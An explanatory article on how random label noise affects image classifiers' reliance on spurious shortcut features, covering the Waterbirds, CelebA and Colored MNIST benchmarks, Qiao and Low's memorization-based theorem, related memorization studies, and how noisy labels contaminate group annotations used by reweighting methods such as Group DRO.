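# How label noise affects robustness to spurious correlations in image classifiers

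## What are spurious correlations and label noise, and how are they tested together?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from training data, which consists of images labeled by class. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels. Two problems in the data can cause the classifier to learn the wrong patterns. A spurious correlation is a link between some feature of the images and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Label noise means that some labels name the wrong class. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, although a dataset can have both.

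In a well-known case of spurious correlation, networks that were supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens visible in different hospitals' scans instead of signs of the disease (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*). The survey traces such correlations mostly to the way people collect data. A small data set may fit several rules equally well, some combinations of class and circumstance may be far more common than others, and chance alone can produce a pattern in a sample. The token is called a shortcut feature because it carries the spurious correlation, while the diseased tissue is the core feature, which defines the class.

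### Waterbirds

In hospital data nobody knows exactly how strong the shortcut is, so most experiments use data where somebody planted it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the data set Waterbirds for this purpose. They cut birds out of the photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each class appear on the matching background. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*,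 list the counts for the 4,795 training images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Each cell of the table is a group, which contains all images that share a class and a value of the shortcut feature. The shortcut predicts the right class in the majority groups (landbirds on land and waterbirds on water) and the wrong class in the two minority groups. A classifier that uses only the background, labeling every water scene "waterbird" and every land scene "landbird", gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right and the 240 minority-group images wrong. The correlation strength, γ, is the share of training images whose true class the shortcut predicts correctly, which is 0.95 here.

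A single accuracy figure hides this failure, so researchers report two. Worst-group accuracy is the test accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst. Average accuracy, as Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, define it, weights each group by its share of the training set. If acc(g) is the test accuracy in group g, n(g) the number of training images in that group and n the total, then

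- worst-group accuracy = the minimum of acc(g) over all groups
- average accuracy = the sum over all groups of (n(g) / n) × acc(g)

The weighting matters because the Waterbirds test set does not have the training set's proportions. Sagawa and colleagues placed half the test birds of each class on land and half on water, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few rare images to measure accuracy on them reliably. A classifier that used only the background would get half of the test images right, but its reported average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, would be 95%, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

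The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), called ordinary training from here on. It minimizes the average loss over all training images. An image's loss is smaller when the classifier assigns a higher probability to the given label, and is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. Each image counts equally regardless of its group, so the two minority groups in Waterbirds make up only 5% of the average.

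Ordinary training on Waterbirds typically reaches 97.3% average accuracy and 62.6% worst-group accuracy, according to Jo and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues had earlier measured 97.3% and 60.0%. The average stays high despite the low worst-group accuracy because the rare groups count for so little in it. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, it has 1.2% of the weight, so misclassifying 37% of it lowers average accuracy by less than half a point.

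The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified every training image correctly, in all four groups, but misclassified 40% of new images in the worst group. It had fitted the rare training images without learning a rule that worked on others like them. Fitting individual images by their incidental details instead of by a general rule is called memorization, and it is the only way a network can fit wrong labels. The baseline also depends considerably on the training settings. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after a small number of passes through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give.

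### CelebA and Colored MNIST

Two other data sets recur in the experiments. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to decide whether the person has blond hair. The shortcut is gender, which correlates naturally with hair color in the data. The 162,770 training images comprise 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women, and only 1,387 blond men. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, ordinary training reaches 94.9% average accuracy and 47.7% worst-group accuracy.

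CelebA is a less clear-cut case than Waterbirds. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so a classifier given only gender would always predict "not blond". Gender changes the probability of blond hair but not the best guess. For this reason, researchers usually count blond men as the one minority group, and a single value of γ describes the data poorly. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, also raise the possibility that gender is harder for a network to learn than hair color, which would make CelebA a milder test than its group counts suggest.

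Colored MNIST, introduced by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), consists of handwritten digits colored red or green. Digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, and color correlates with the label. According to *Fishr* (2021), which evaluates a new training method on this dataset, color agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% at test time. The version that Jo and colleagues use has 30,000 training images. In each class, 80% of the images have the usual color, so roughly 24,000 images belong to the majority groups and 6,000 to the minority groups. Ordinary training reaches only 3.4% worst-group accuracy on this version.

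Colored MNIST also has label noise by design. Its makers flipped 25% of the labels at random before adding the color, so that color would predict the label better than the digit's shape does. A classifier that ignores color can therefore score no more than about 75%, and a worst-group accuracy of 73%, near the best in Jo and colleagues' comparison, is close to that limit. Some data sets called Colored MNIST lack this noise, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, describe a version without it, on which some of their classifiers exceed 95% in the worst group.

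All of these benchmarks have only two classes and two values of the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues criticize Waterbirds and CelebA for this simplicity. They also object that networks learn the shortcut in both datasets very early in training, which makes the minority groups easier to find than they may be in other datasets.

### How common wrong labels are

The noise rate η is the share of labels that are wrong. Most experiments use symmetric noise, which flips every label with the same probability regardless of the image. With K classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − η and changes to each of the other classes with probability η / (K − 1). In a two-class problem like Waterbirds, the labels carry no information about the true class at η = 0.5.

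The noise rates in these experiments can be compared with the error rates of human labelers. Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, motivate their work by stating that up to 40% of the labels in human-annotated image data can be wrong. The figure comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), for which Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Three workers labeled each image. A single worker's label was wrong for about 18% of the images, and a majority vote of the three reduced this to 9%. The error rate reaches 40% only if one picks a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, which Wei and colleagues did deliberately to create a hard data set.

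A rate of 40% can also arise without such selection. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, one worker labeled each image and 40.2% of the labels were wrong. The same workers' error rate was 25.6% when judged by 20 broader categories. Wei and colleagues also list estimates of 38% for Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing images from the web, and 20% for the food images of Food-101N. More careful curation lowers the rate. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets are wrong, with 0.5% for CIFAR-10 and 5.8% for ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. For these estimates, an algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five workers reviewed each flagged image that was checked.

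A 10% noise rate is therefore roughly what three hurried annotators produce by vote on easy classes, and 20% is roughly what one of them produces alone. A rate of 30% is plausible for fine distinctions or labels scraped from the web, but it is probably too high for a two-class task, given how much broader categories reduced errors on CIFAR-100. Real errors also cluster among classes that look alike, such as trucks and automobiles, a pattern that symmetric noise does not reproduce. Waterbirds has errors of this sort. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three of its species are labeled "waterbird" but should be labeled "landbird".

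Qiao and Low give another reason to take label noise seriously even when annotators are careful. Some images lack the information needed to determine their class because of a bad crop or an obstructed view. In training, a label that nobody could infer from the image acts much like a wrong one.

### The standard experiment

In the usual test, the experimenter takes a benchmark with a known shortcut, treats its labels as correct, and adds noise to the training labels. Each label is flipped at random with probability 10%, 20% or 30%, independently of the bird and the background. The experimenter then trains a classifier on the noisy labels, usually starting from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. The validation set, used to choose settings such as the learning rate, normally keeps its original labels and often has group annotations. The experimenter measures worst-group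 accuracy against the original test labels and repeats the run with new random draws to see how much the result varies.

Oh and colleagues ran this experiment on Waterbirds and CelebA. Their results for ordinary training, in percent:

| Share of labels flipped | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.7 | 96.9 | 48.7 | 95.2 |
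| 10% | 64.8 | 94.5 | 47.7 | 92.7 |
| 20% | 64.9 | 91.3 | 48.0 | 89.1 |
| 30% | 62.9 | 89.3 | 48.5 | 85.8 |

Ordinary training appears fairly robust to label noise in these results. Its worst-group accuracy falls by six points on Waterbirds, about as much as the results at 30% noise vary between runs, and hardly changes on CelebA. Average accuracy drops further than worst-group accuracy on both data sets, but worst-group accuracy has less room to fall because the classifier already misclassifies a third or half of that group.

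Qiao and Low started from a stronger baseline. They divided the Waterbirds training data into two subsets, one with twice as many minority images as the other, gave both subsets equal weight in training, and chose the settings that performed best on the worst group in validation. Ordinary training then reached 81.5% accuracy on the worst group with clean labels and 64.6% with 10% of the labels flipped. The second figure is almost the same as Oh and colleagues' result at that noise rate. Noise may erase the gains that careful tuning made for the minority groups, and do less harm to a classifier that never had those gains. Two experiments with different set-ups can't establish this, but they show that the measured damage depends heavily on the baseline.

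Versions of this protocol differ in which labels they corrupt, so their noise rates are not directly comparable. Stromberg and colleagues study last-layer retraining, which keeps a trained network's features fixed and refits only its final linear layer. They train the network on clean labels and add noise only to the refitting data, which is half of the validation set. For Waterbirds, that is about 600 images in which bird type and background are already uncorrelated. Jo and colleagues corrupt the labels of the full training set, so the noise affects every stage. The problem at 20% noise is therefore much easier in the first setup than in the second.

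Symmetric noise flips the same proportion of labels in every group, so larger groups get more wrong labels. If 20% of the Waterbirds training labels flip, about 960 images are mislabeled, and about 910 of them come from the majority groups. With clean labels, 56 forest scenes are labeled "waterbird", and all of them show waterbirds. After the flips, about 45 of those images keep the label, and about 700 landbird images gain it.

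The main difficulty is that rare images and mislabeled images both have high loss. Suppose a network relies on the background and assigns a probability of 95% to "landbird" for any bird in a forest. A correctly labeled landbird there has a loss of about 0.05. A correctly labeled waterbird in the forest has a loss of about 3.0, and so does a landbird mislabeled as a waterbird, because the loss depends only on the probability of the given label. Research on spurious correlations has mostly treated high-loss images as rare and informative, and given them more weight in training. Research on label noise, as Oh and colleagues point out, has mostly treated low-loss images as correctly labeled, and given high-loss images less weight or none. At 20% noise, the forest images labeled "waterbird" include 700 with wrong labels and 45 with correct ones. The first approach gives all of them extra weight,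 and the second gives all of them less weight or none.

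## Why does label noise push a classifier towards the shortcut?

Random label errors shrink the advantage of classifying by the object instead of the shortcut, but they don't reverse it. Suppose symmetric noise has flipped 20% of the labels in Waterbirds. A landbird then has an 80% chance of being labelled "landbird", whether it appears in a forest or on a lake, so the true class is still the best guess for every image. A classifier that predicts the true class agrees with 80% of the noisy labels, while one that uses the background agrees with 77%. Without noise, the difference would be five percentage points instead of three.

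Qiao and Low prove that, with two classes, unlimited training data and a symmetric noise rate η below one half, the classifier with the lowest average loss still picks the true class for every image. The noise only lowers its confidence from 1 to 1 − η. The damage must therefore come from the limited size of real training sets, which lets a large network fit wrong labels individually.

### How many images each classifier has to memorize

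A large enough network can reach zero training error even on noisy labels, by learning a general rule and memorizing the labels that the rule fails to predict. Qiao and Low compare two idealized classifiers of this kind, one whose rule uses only the core feature and one whose rule uses only the shortcut. Both are fitted to the same n noisy labels.

The core-feature classifier has to memorize every mislabeled image, which makes nη images. The shortcut classifier has to memorize the mislabeled images in the majority groups (nγη) and the correctly labeled images in the minority groups (n(1 − γ)(1 − η)). Mislabeled minority images already fit its rule: a waterbird in a forest whose label has flipped to "landbird" now has exactly the label that the forest predicts. The totals are

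- core-feature classifier: nη
- shortcut classifier: n[γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]

The difference is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η). This is the core feature's advantage, measured in images that the network does not have to memorize. For 1,000 training images and a correlation strength of 0.99, the expected numbers are:

| Noise rate | Core-feature classifier memorizes | Shortcut classifier memorizes | Core feature's advantage |
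|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2 |

Mislabeled majority images account for nearly all of the memorization, but they add equally to both classifiers' totals, so they don't change the core-feature classifier's advantage. That advantage shrinks because each of the few mislabeled minority images adds one to the core-feature classifier's total and removes one from the shortcut classifier's. With ten minority images and 25% noise, 2.5 are mislabeled on average, which reduces the advantage by five images.

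The core feature's advantage shrinks even more as a share of the images that a shortcut classifier must memorize. With clean labels, a classifier that learns the core feature doesn't have to memorize any images. At 25% noise it has to memorize 250, which is 2% fewer than the shortcut classifier's 255. Waterbirds has 240 minority images, so with clean labels a classifier that learns the core feature memorizes 240 fewer images than the shortcut classifier. At 20% noise it memorizes 144 fewer, out of about 1,100 that the shortcut classifier would have to memorize.

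### Qiao and Low's theorem

Label noise shrinks the core features' advantage in this count but doesn't remove it, so the count alone doesn't explain why a network would choose the shortcut. In Qiao and Low's theorem, the size of the weights favors the shortcut. They study a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and predicts one of two classes from the sign of the sum. Its inputs are core features, shortcut features and many nuisance features. The nuisance features represent the incidental details of a photograph as random values that differ from image to image and are unrelated to the class.

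The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The classifier is overparameterized. It has far more weights than there are training images, so it can fit any set of labels.
- The core features are sufficient. With clean labels, a linear classifier could separate the two classes perfectly by the core features alone.
- The shortcut is simpler. A classifier needs smaller weights to use it than to use the core features.
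- Training prefers small weights. Among all classifiers that fit the training labels, gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tends towards the one with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Qiao and Low take the last assumption from earlier theory. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the weights towards the separator with the widest margin. This is the separator with the smallest weights among those that classify every image with a fixed margin.

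The first step of the proof is to calculate how much memorization adds to the norm of the classifier's weights. In thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost perpendicular. The classifier can therefore memorize an image by adding a small multiple of that image's nuisance vector to the weights, which changes the image's score and hardly affects any other. Each addition raises the squared norm by about the same amount, C, and these amounts add up because the vectors are nearly perpendicular.

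Let A_core be the squared norm of the weights that the core-feature classifier puts on the core features, and A_short the corresponding figure for the shortcut classifier. The squared norms of the whole classifiers are then approximately

- core-feature classifier: A_core + nηC
- shortcut classifier: A_short + n[γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]C

Subtracting one from the other gives the theorem. With high probability, the core-feature classifier has the larger norm if

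A_core − A_short ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C.

The left side of the condition is the extra weight needed to use the core feature, and the right side is the memorization that the core feature saves. Label noise lowers the right side, so it makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose, for illustration, that using the core feature adds as much squared norm as memorizing seven images. In the example with 1,000 images, using the core feature reduces the number of images to memorize by ten when labels are clean, so the classifier that uses it has the smaller norm. Above 15% noise, the reduction is less than seven images, and the shortcut classifier has the smaller norm.

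A stronger correlation has the same effect as more noise, since both shrink the right side. At γ = 1 there are no minority images, and at η = 0.5 the labels are random. In both cases the core feature saves nothing over the shortcut, so any difference in simplicity determines which feature the classifier uses.

The theorem compares two pure classifiers, while a trained one can mix both features. Qiao and Low point out that a mixture can have an even smaller norm than the pure shortcut classifier. Their theorem therefore gives a condition under which training will not end at the pure core-feature classifier, but it doesn't determine how much of the core feature the final classifier uses. The proof also treats the average amount that memorizing an image adds to the norm as the same for both classifiers, which is an approximation. Qiao and Low acknowledge that the left side of the inequality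 is unknown for real images such as those in Waterbirds. The theorem therefore gives the direction in which noise pushes, but it can't be used to calculate the noise rate at which a classifier for Waterbirds would switch.

### The simulation

Qiao and Low tested the prediction on artificial data with 5 core, 5 shortcut and 3,000 nuisance dimensions. They fitted a logistic regression to 1,000 training examples, 990 majority and 10 minority (a correlation strength of 0.99). The core and shortcut features had the same number of dimensions and the same amount of random variation, and the core feature was at least as informative as the shortcut at every noise rate. Earlier theories had explained the preference for shortcuts by assuming that the core feature is the noisier of the two.

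Without label noise, the classifier was almost perfect on new minority examples, though it had seen only ten in training. As the noise rate rose, its error grew much more on the minority groups than on the majority groups. In a version with one core and one shortcut dimension, the decision boundary is a line, which tilted towards the shortcut as noise increased. The pattern stayed the same when Qiao and Low mixed all the features with a random projection, so it does not depend on each feature having its own input.

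They also trained the two pure classifiers separately and compared their norms. With clean labels the shortcut classifier had the larger norm, and as noise rose it tended to have the smaller one. This matches the reversal the theorem describes, but only qualitatively. The experiment made the two features equally difficult instead of building in the gap in simplicity that the theorem requires, so it can't confirm the exact threshold.

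With noisy labels, larger training sets reduced the test error in all groups. This follows from the formula, because the core feature's advantage grows in proportion to n while the extra weight needed to use it stays roughly the same. Matching the advantage from a clean data set takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2η) times as many images, which is twice as many at 25% noise and five times as many at 40%. This assumes that the new images contain the same share of minority examples as the old ones.

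Penalizing large weights in the training loss is a standard remedy for overfitting, but it looks less promising under label noise. The shortcut classifier then has the smaller weights, so the penalty may favor it. Qiao and Low suggest this based on the measured weight norms, but they did not separately test different penalties.

### When the shortcut follows the wrong label

In Colored MNIST, the shortcut can be the better choice even with unlimited data, because *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which introduced the dataset, assigned each color based on the already noisy label. When a "3" received the wrong label, its color usually matched that wrong label.

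An alternative is to draw the color from the true class and flip the labels afterwards. This corresponds to the usual experiment on Waterbirds, where the background is fixed before anyone adds noise. With 25% noise and a color that matches its source 85% of the time, the average over the two training sets in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the two orders give very different data:

| | Color drawn from the noisy label | Color drawn from the true class |
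|---|---|---|
| Training labels that color predicts | 85% | 67.5% |
| Training labels that shape predicts | 75% | 75% |
| True classes that color predicts (γ) | 67.5% | 85% |

With the original order, color is the better predictor of the training labels by ten points. A classifier that sees both features should therefore follow color whenever they disagree, and collecting more images of the same kind would only reinforce this. The argument doesn't depend on memorization. Because the classifier is trained on the noisy labels, the 67.5% rate at which color predicts the true class understates the strength of the shortcut.

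When color follows the noisy label, it predicts 85% of the labels at any noise rate. Shape predicts a fraction 1 − η of them, where η is the noise rate, so color becomes the better predictor once noise exceeds 15%. When color follows the true class instead, shape remains the better predictor at any noise rate below 50%.

In the original results, a network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data, where the link between color and label is reversed. Color alone would give 85% on the training data, so the network had probably memorized some images as well. The same kind of network trained on grayscale images, which hide the color, reached 73.5% on the training data and 73.0% on the test data.

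Which order is realistic depends on where the shortcut comes from. If a hospital chose each patient's scanner based on the diagnosis on file, the scanner's marks would match that diagnosis whether or not it was correct. A bird's surroundings, by contrast, don't depend on the label an annotator later gives it. A correlation can also come from how images are selected. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a version of Colored MNIST in which color is random at first, and then most of the images where color and label match are kept and most of the others are discarded. Color matches the label about as often as in the original dataset, but the relation between image and label is the same in the training and test data, so color adds no information about the label beyond what the shape provides.

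Qiao and Low also trained a small network on Colored MNIST at several noise rates, for 5,000 steps without early stopping. They tested it on images whose color points to the wrong class 90% of the time. They measured memorization by how often the network predicted the wrong label given to a mislabeled training image.

| Noise rate | Test accuracy | Mislabeled training images that received their wrong label |
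|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | – |
| 5% | 89.2% | 26.6% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 31.7% |
| 15% | 63.1% | 53.7% |
| 25% | 39.5% | 74.5% |

Qiao and Low do not say outright whether they drew the color before or after flipping the labels, so the result at 25% noise may combine both effects. The results at 5% and 10% are easier to interpret because shape predicts the training labels better than color under either order. A classifier trained on unlimited data would follow the shape at these rates, so the 19-point loss at 10% noise has to come from the finite training set or incomplete training. This is probably the best evidence that the finite-data mechanism operates in a neural network and not only in a linear model. Some training methods designed to ignore the color lost much less accuracy in this experiment, though they had no clear advantage on photographs.

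### Networks memorize minority images even with clean labels

The theorem assumes that a network will memorize exceptions when it could learn the core feature instead. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 support this for minority images with clean labels. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the network first uses the shortcut to classify the majority images correctly and confidently. The loss on these images then levels off, so they provide little further signal for learning the core feature, and the network overfits the minority images.

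Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, isolated the role of memorization in a linear model similar to Qiao and Low's. The shortcut matched the class in 90% of the training examples, and they scaled it up fivefold so the model would learn it faster than the core feature. In one version, the examples had no incidental details. The model learned the shortcut first, but it could reduce the high loss on the minority examples only by shifting to the core feature. It did so, and classified new minority examples correctly. In the other version, each example had its own random details. The model used them to memorize the minority examples, which brought the training loss to zero, and it never shifted to the core feature.

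They also prove a version of this result, which suggests that more data helps less than it does in Qiao and Low's simulation. Even as the number of training examples grows without limit, the classifier's predictions for new examples still follow the shortcut if it is strong enough relative to the incidental details. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because their models rest on different assumptions about how the shortcut's strength compares with those details. Together they suggest that more data will help when the shortcut is only somewhat easier to learn than the core feature, but may not help when it is much easier.

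Bayat and colleagues estimated how much each Waterbirds training image affects the network's prediction for that same image. Their score is the probability the network assigns to the image's label after training with the image, minus the probability after training without it. A high score means the network could not have inferred the label from the other images. Ordinary training produced higher scores for the minority groups than for the majority groups.

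You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for memorization inside the network. Their ResNet-50 had the following accuracies on Waterbirds:

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

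The accuracy gap between training and test images is over 12 points in each minority group and less than 1.5 points in each majority group. You et al. then disabled up to three of the network's channels (filters that each respond to some pattern in the image), choosing those to which a group's loss was most sensitive. Training accuracy shifted by up to 12 points in the minority groups and by no more than 2.2 points in the majority groups.

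These channels seem to hold information about particular training images, because You and colleagues report that test accuracy in the minority groups stayed relatively stable when they modified the channels. The 12-point shift is only 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, and a group that the network classifies correctly half the time has many images close to the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance will flip some of them. If closeness to the boundary were the whole explanation, however, the test images should have been affected as well.

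In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) tested CelebA images with a technique that other researchers had developed to detect memorized mislabeled images. It removes neurons one at a time until the prediction for a chosen image flips, while keeping the predictions for other images intact. If very few removals are enough, the network has probably memorized the image.Pictures of 100 blond men needed considerably fewer removals than pictures of 100 people from the other groups, so the technique also picks out rare images that are correctly labeled.

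The next experiments examined whether memorization causes harm or merely accompanies it. Removing the neurons tied to a single blond man raised worst-group accuracy on the test set in about 75% of cases. Another experiment trained a network with a layer in which all images share some neurons and each training image also has access to its own random selection of the others, so that memorization can settle in the unshared neurons. Worst-group accuracy leveled off at about 45% with all neurons active, but was about 80% with only the shared neurons active. Both figures came from the same training run, so the network had learned enough about hair color to classify most blond men correctly, and the memorizing neurons were interfering.

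*FairDropout* and the study by You and colleagues both locate memorization in a small number of neurons, but *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning is spread across the whole network. Early layers mostly encode the shortcut, and later layers mostly lose the core feature. Both findings can hold, because a network may memorize exceptions in a few neurons and still rely on the shortcut throughout.

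None of these image experiments added wrong labels, so this account of how a network memorizes both minority and mislabeled images is partly inference. In Waterbirds with clean labels, 240 images have labels that conflict with the background, and all of them favor classifying by the bird. At 20% noise, about 1,100 images have such labels, but only 192 of these are correctly labeled minority images. The other 911 are mislabeled majority images, whose labels also conflict with the bird, so no general rule can fit them. A network that reaches zero training loss has to memorize these 911 images, and it can then use the same capacity to memorize the 192.

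Label noise also weakens the training signal for the core feature. In a simple case, the core feature and the shortcut each have two possible values, and the classifier has already fitted the shortcut as well as it can. The average gradient towards using the core feature is then proportional to γ(1 − γ)(1 − 2η), where η is the noise rate. The factor 1 − 2η is the same one that appears in the memorization count. At 20% noise, the signal is 40% weaker than with clean labels. The mislabeled images also add considerable random variation to it.

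However, memorizing wrong labels isn't always harmful. The damage depends on whether a model memorizes them instead of learning the general rule or in addition to learning it. Bayat and colleagues trained models on a small regression problem until each fitted noisy targets almost exactly. When the inputs contained faint incidental details, the model learned the true function and used the details only to fit the errors in the targets, so it still predicted well on new inputs. When the details were ten times as strong, the model relied on them more and learned the function only partially. Without any details, it distorted the function to fit every wrong target, and its predictions for new inputs were useless.

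### What the linear theory leaves out

A linear model receives the core feature and the shortcut as inputs, but a neural network has to construct both from pixels, and the order in which it constructs them can matter. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network for which the core feature is harder to construct than the shortcut. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The class depends on whether the first two values are equal, so neither is informative alone. The third value is the shortcut, which usually matches the class.

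The network provably learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast, and the shortcut then hinders learning of the core feature. Once the network classifies the majority examples with a wide margin, learning slows and the core feature stays weak. If the minority share shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% in the majority groups and 0% in the minority groups. This happens even with enough training data to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut.

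LaBonte and Muthukumar's model has no label noise and uses fresh examples at every training step, so the network can't gain anything by memorizing. Memorization is therefore not the only route to the shortcut. Bayat and colleagues' linear model recovered completely when memorization was impossible, but that result doesn't carry over to nonlinear networks with very few minority examples. When the minority share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar find preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature without forgetting the shortcut. How label noise would change the timing is an open question, which the linear theory can't answer because it compares only finished classifiers.

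Practical training also differs from the theory in that researchers usually start from a pretrained network and often stop training before it fits every label. Both reduce memorization. In Qiao and Low's experiment on Waterbirds without group annotations, ordinary training reproduced 28% of the wrong training labels at 10% noise and 35% at 25% noise, compared with 75% on Colored MNIST at the higher rate. These figures may overstate memorization, because a two-class classifier that misclassifies a mislabeled image for any reason will reproduce its wrong label. At 10% noise, the network misclassified 26.5% of the test images, close to the 28% of wrong training labels it reproduced.

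That experiment is also weak evidence for a shift towards the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy fell by 17 points at 10% noise, but average accuracy fell by just as much, from 90.3% to 73.5%. Accuracy in the majority groups can't have been higher than about 82%, and a classifier that had switched to using the background would have stayed close to 100% there, so most of the damage seems to have been a general loss of accuracy rather than a shift to the background. Oh and colleagues' results don't isolate a shift either, because average accuracy dropped more than worst-group accuracy. Qiao and Low suspect that ordinary training suffers less from this failure in practice than in their theory. The push towards the shortcut is well established in linear models and visible in Colored MNIST, but its size is unknown for pretrained networks on photographs.

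## Do group or environment annotations protect against wrong class labels?

Many methods against spurious correlations use annotations beyond the class label. A group annotation records the value of the shortcut feature, such as the background behind a bird, which together with the class determines the group. An environment annotation records where an image came from, such as the hospital or the camera, without identifying the shortcut. Group annotations help considerably when the class labels are right. When some labels are wrong, the benefit depends heavily on whether the groups are based on the true classes or the noisy labels, which experimenters don't always report.

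### Upweighting, downsampling and Group DRO

Group upweighting multiplies each image's loss by n / (k × n(g)), where n is the number of training images, k the number of groups and n(g) the size of the image's group. All groups then contribute equally to the total. In Waterbirds, an image of a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land. Group balancing has the same aim, but draws the same number of images from every group for each training step. Group downsampling discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images.

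Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa and colleagues developed in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. If L(g) is the average loss in group g, the objective is

minimize, over all classifiers, the maximum of L(g) over all groups.

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of the groups with high loss, then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss. It remains a standard baseline. Delzer and Bender (2026) re-tested it with both true and automatically inferred group labels in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

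With clean labels, Group DRO and group balancing work well on Waterbirds. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured worst-group accuracy of 85.7% for Group DRO and about 88% for group balancing, compared with 66% to 80% for ordinary training, depending on data augmentation and early stopping. These results all used a pretrained network. Without pretraining, both methods scored about 51% in the worst group, no better than guessing.

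Joshi and colleagues use memorization to explain why simple balancing beats group DRO, a method designed for the worst group. The network sees each of the few minority images so often that it soon memorizes them, and their loss drops below that of the majority groups. Group DRO then moves weight back to the majority groups, where the shortcut works.

### How wrong labels contaminate the groups

In practice, annotators form groups from each image's background and given class label. A landbird in a forest that is mislabeled as a waterbird therefore goes into the group "waterbirds on land". Landbirds on land are so numerous that mislabeling even a small share of them can make them outnumber the real waterbirds in that group.

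Let m be the number of true minority images in a group and M the number of images of the other class on the same background. At noise rate η, the share of the observed group that is mislabeled is

Mη / (Mη + m(1 − η)).

For waterbirds on land, m is 56 and M is 3,498. For landbirds on water, m is 184 and M is 1,057. The expected numbers are:

| Noise rate | Real waterbirds in "waterbirds on land" | Mislabeled landbirds in it | Mislabeled share | Mislabeled share of "landbirds on water" |
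|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 | 35 | 39% | 5% |
| 10% | 50 | 350 | 87% | 39% |
| 20% | 45 | 700 | 94% | 59% |
| 30% | 39 | 1,049 | 96% | 71% |

When more than 1.6% of class labels are wrong, the smallest group, waterbirds on land, contains more mislabeled landbirds than real waterbirds. Most human annotation has a higher error rate than that. But the majority groups stay almost clean, and even at 10% noise, only 0.2% of the images labeled as landbirds on land show waterbirds.

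Upweighting these observed groups makes the noise worse for the common images. At 10% noise, a mislabeled landbird on land sits in a group of 400 images and a correctly labeled one in a group of about 3,150, so the mislabeled one counts nearly eight times as much. There are nine correct labels for each wrong one, and the extra weight almost cancels that majority. The following table gives the share of the training weight that goes to wrong labels, for the images of each true group:

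| True group | Ordinary training | Equal weight for each observed group |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 10% | 47% |
| Waterbirds on water | 10% | 28% |
| Landbirds on water | 10% | 3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10% | 1% |

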